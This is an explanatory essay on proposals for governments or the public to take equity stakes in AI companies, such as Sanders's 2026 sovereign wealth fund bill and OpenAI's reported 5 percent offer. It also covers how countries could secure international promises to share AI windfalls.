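A government could avoid many of these difficulties by passing a law that requires the firm to hand over a stake in itself. But people would then have to trust the government to pass the gains on. In 2026 American politicians and AI firms discussed making such a promise to Americans. A few researchers have proposed similar promises to other countries, which would find them much harder to enforce.

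### Half of every large AI company

The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, introduced on 18 June 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from powerful AI models, AI chips, AI data centres or advanced robots. Each would have to issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury owned half of the company.

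A company with 100 shares would therefore issue another 100. If it was worth $1,000 beforehand, each share would fall from $10 to $5, and the existing owners would together lose $500. The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, including any shares with extra votes, so it would also control half the votes. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast those votes and manage the fund.

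Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth about $7 trillion at current prices.

The bill would give companies that combine AI with other businesses 90 days to split. Alphabet, for example, would have to separate its AI models from its search engine. The deadline is unrealistic, given that AT&T had about two years to break itself up in the 1980s. The split would settle how much of Alphabet's profit comes from AI. The bill would also stop companies with other businesses, such as Microsoft and Amazon, from owning shares in AI developers. That would end most of the deals in which a developer buys computing power from a part-owner.

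The fund's share could not shrink as a company grew, because the company would have to issue a share to the fund for every share it issued to an investor or employee. This closes a loophole that could weaken the Windfall Clause, but it makes raising money expensive. Suppose a company worth $1,000 raises $100 from new investors. It is now worth $1,100, and the fund's half has risen from $500 to $550, so the earlier private owners have in effect given the public half of the new money. The American Action Forum, a free-market think-tank, warns that the plan would slow innovation. This rule is a good reason to agree, since AI developers raise money often.

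#### Where the yearly payment would come from

Sanders's office expects the fund to start by paying each American more than $1,000 a year, which is 5 percent of $7 trillion divided among about 340 million people. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend that amount, so Congress would have to vote for the money every year, and nobody would have a legal right to it. The Supreme Court held in 1960 that even workers who have paid Social Security taxes for years have no contractual right to their benefits.

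Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, although the fund was worth more in 2025. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depended on the annual budget, regardless of the formula in the law.

The cash is also uncertain. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), though he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. If the companies trade at 25 times their profits, they earn only about $560 billion in total.

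Cameron (2026), in the critical newsletter post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, notes that the promised 5 percent is about ten times what technology companies usually pay in dividends. At half a percent, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. Cameron concludes that the public must eventually choose between keeping its shares to steer the companies and selling them for money to spend. This is close to right for the next few years, while developers spend most of what they earn on data centres and research. It is too strong in the long run, because a mature company can pay large dividends for decades without anyone selling a share.

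#### The case for shares instead of taxes

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the writing, code and conversations of hundreds of millions of people, who should therefore share in the gains. He also wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Some in the industry agree that the public should share in the gains. In 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

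A tax can raise the money without shares. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, much like an owner with 21 percent of the shares and no votes. Owning half of the shares as well would raise its claim to about 60 percent of profits, but Congress could reach the same figure by raising the tax rate. Shares also carry votes and, as with Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, can be worth a great deal years before the company pays much tax.

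Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes. If judges treated the levy as a seizure of property instead of a tax, the Constitution would require the government to pay for the shares.

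### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's 5 percent

Trump has favoured the idea in general terms. On 5 June he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Officials discussed two ways to do it, according to a Semafor report cited in eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. One was a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government. The other was to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

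The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details as of July. In October, TIME asked Trump about taking a stake, and he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." By early December he had not announced a plan.

OpenAI's offer is more specific, but it is known only from press reports. Sam Altman wanted the leading AI companies to give 5 percent of their shares to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). The stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, according to Decrypt's *OpenAI Offers US Government a $42 Billion Slice of Itself* (2026). Altman put the idea to Trump and to the commerce and treasury secretaries, and hoped that Anthropic, Google and Meta would give similar stakes.

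The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Cameron cites a later Washington Sun report that Altman had privately rejected such a plan. Sanders, who met Altman in June, said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about giving up half. Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement by early December.

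Split equally among Americans, $42.6 billion comes to about $125 each. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value a year, each person would get about $6 a year. The offer would matter to household budgets only if OpenAI's value rose enormously or several other companies joined.

### Shares now or payments later

A shareholder doesn't need a trigger, a growth statistic or a payment date, so the disputes that Argentina and Greece had with their investors could not arise. It also doesn't matter how much the company would lose by breaking its promise, because it has already handed over the shares.

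The table compares a stake with the Windfall Clause in a world economy of $100 trillion. The last two columns give the owner's share of profit, including any that the company reinvests.

| Firm's yearly profit | Owed under the 2020 brackets | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |
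| $2 trillion | $209 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

The public would get more from a 5 percent stake in the firm than from the clause unless the firm earns over about $1.3 trillion a year. A government could also sell the stake today.

#### Losses

Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is right in that the Treasury would not have paid for the shares. But once people receive $1,000 a year, they plan around it. If the fund lost 70 percent of its value, the same 5 percent payout would fall to about $300. Such a loss would probably come in a slump, when other tax revenue was falling too. The Congressional Research Service warns that past investment booms in new technologies have often ended in a crash, and that the public may bear part of the cost.

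According to Zuckerman (2026) in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Norway's fund is worth well over $2 trillion and is spread across thousands of companies around the world, which makes Norwegians less dependent on oil. By contrast, an American AI fund that could not sell its shares would tie public payments to one industry. Zuckerman also reports a common objection that a government with a large deficit would have to borrow to build a fund. The objection applies to buying shares, but not to Sanders's levy or OpenAI's gift.

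#### A later government can sell

Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that since the 1950s the federal government has usually held company shares only during bailouts. After bailing out Chrysler with loan guarantees in 1980, the government received a contingent claim in the form of warrants to buy the carmaker's shares at $13 each. By 1983 the shares were worth more than twice that, and Chrysler asked the government to give the warrants up. The Treasury auctioned them instead, and Chrysler bought them back for $311 million.

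The auction gave taxpayers a much fairer exit than Greece's price formula gave its investors, but it also ended taxpayers' claim on Chrysler's later growth. A future administration that needed money could sell AI shares in the same way, possibly when prices were low. Sanders's bill bars selling the shares to fund the payouts, but a later Congress could change that rule by an ordinary vote.

Putting the shares into people's own accounts would make this harder, because the government would have to take property from millions of owners. But the owners might sell too early. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply. Trump Accounts partly avoid this problem by locking the money up until the child turns 18. OpenAI's 5 percent, shared among roughly 73 million American children, would come to about $580 each. The law currently limits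 Trump Accounts to broad index funds, so Congress would have to amend it before they could hold these shares.

#### A regulator that owns shares

A government that owns a stake in a company gains when the company grows. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a $60 billion stake, 2 percent of a $3 trillion company. Suppose officials are deciding whether to delay an unsafe model that would raise OpenAI's value by 10 percent, or $85 billion. The delay would cost the public fund about $4 billion if it held 5 percent of the company, and $43 billion if it held half. The 21 percent profit tax already creates some of this conflict of interest, but with a share price, officials would see the loss the same day.

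Sandler, in *State Capitalism in America*, describes federal departments that have already bought stakes in companies and promised to use state power to make them more valuable. OpenAI made its offer shortly after the administration delayed the release of GPT-5.6 and temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's best models. A company in that position has an obvious reason to want its regulator to own part of it. Zuckerman suspects that a fund would mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

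Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government a reason never to let these companies fail. The bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money.

In other respects Sanders's plan has the opposite bias to a passive 5 percent stake. The commission's representatives on company boards could put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit without being sued for it. Commissioners could not own AI shares, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections against removal since 2020, so a president might still gain control of half the votes in every large AI company. Nonvoting shares would avoid that danger and still bring in the money, and Congress could restrain the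 companies through safety laws.

### Promises to other countries

Sanders's bill attributes AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence", but it would pay only people in the United States. OpenAI's offer is also limited to one government.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses giving poorer countries computing power, access to AI systems, or money. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, who led the Windfall Clause research, proposed that participating countries regulate advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep AI chips from countries that refused to join. The same year, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI that would rely on voluntary contributions.

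None of these has a payment rule, but the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles offshore pays nothing for the first five years at a site. It owes 1 percent of the value of production in the sixth year, and the rate rises one point a year to 7 percent. A site that produced $10 billion a year would owe $100 million in the sixth year and $700 million a year from the twelfth. An international authority would distribute the money among member countries.

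As of 2025 no country had made such a payment. The United States, the country best placed to profit from seabed mining, had the least reason to accept a rule for sharing the proceeds, and it never joined the convention. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, outside the convention's sharing system.

#### Why laws and treaties hold so loosely

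A government can change its mind about a promise it has made in domestic law. In 2015 Britain passed a law that committed it to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid every year. It cut the figure to 0.5 percent in 2021 and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027. It did not have to repeal the law, under which missing the target does not make anything the government does unlawful.

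Countries can usually leave treaties. The Law of the Sea convention requires a year's notice, and the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. A country that leaves often still owes what fell due while it was a member. That does little to protect a windfall promise, because the country could leave a year before the first large payment, much as Greece bought back its warrants. American courts will also follow a newer act of Congress over an older treaty.

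Sovereign immunity makes it harder still for outsiders to collect, because one country's courts generally cannot judge another country or seize most of its property without its consent. The International Court of Justice also needs a country's consent to hear a case against it. In 1986 it ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for supporting rebels and mining its harbours, but the United States had already walked out of the case. The United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply and never paid, and Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991.

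In 2005 Argentina agreed to let English and New York courts hear disputes over its new securities because it needed creditors to accept a large loss, and few would have relied on Argentine courts. Even so, it has left most of the London award unpaid. Others would need a country that led the world in AI, so that country would have no similar reason to accept foreign judges unless the others had something it wanted.

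### What an AI power might need from others

**Chips** are the clearest example of a supplier's leverage. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the best AI processors. In October 2025, China used a similar position in rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. It announced strict export limits, and within three weeks the United States had agreed to lower some tariffs in return for a one-year pause. But the countries with this leverage are mostly rich or powerful already, and they would probably use it for themselves. Taiwan's leverage will also fade as TSMC builds factories in Arizona.

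Some other countries can use energy to bargain. The United Arab Emirates offered land, power and money, and in May 2025 the United States backed a plan for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American chips. A data centre abroad is also a kind of security for a promise, since the host can cut off its electricity if the other side stops paying. Poor countries with little spare power don't have this option.

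**Market access** is more widely spread. Any country can tax AI sales within its borders without waiting for a promise, although a small one may not be able to resist pressure. Canada dropped its 3 percent tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries acting together would be in a stronger position. Suppose American developers sell $300 billion of AI services a year in Europe and make $100 billion of profit on them. If breaking a promise would cost them that market, they would rather pay up to $100 billion a year than lose it. A group that included poorer countries could bargain for a payment to all its members, but the European countries would have to be willing to risk their own access to the best AI for the others' sake.

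O'Keefe's plan relies on **restraint**. In a similar trade, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return for agreeing not to build the weapons. The nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament, but they have kept that promise poorly. An AI power would pay most for restraint from a country that could build dangerous AI itself, which today means mainly China. Smaller countries could offer to keep out developers trying to escape safety rules, but that would be worth something only if nearly all of these countries agreed.

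A poorer country once used a small advantage to secure a binding promise. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, because drug companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Other governments needed the samples to track the disease. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed on a system under which vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts to supply part of their output in a flu pandemic, often about a tenth, free or at affordable prices. Because the contracts bind firms, the promise doesn't depend on states, which can claim sovereign immunity. No flu pandemic has yet tested the system. AI developers have already copied most of the public data they wanted, so countries seeking a similar promise would have to find something that developers still need.

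A rich government could also give other countries shares now, as OpenAI offered to do for the United States. It could not take the shares back by leaving a treaty, but American companies would still be under American law. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, and an American government could freeze foreigners' shares in American companies in the same way. Cash invested by an international body outside the United States would be safer, but the government would have to pay it before any windfall arrived.
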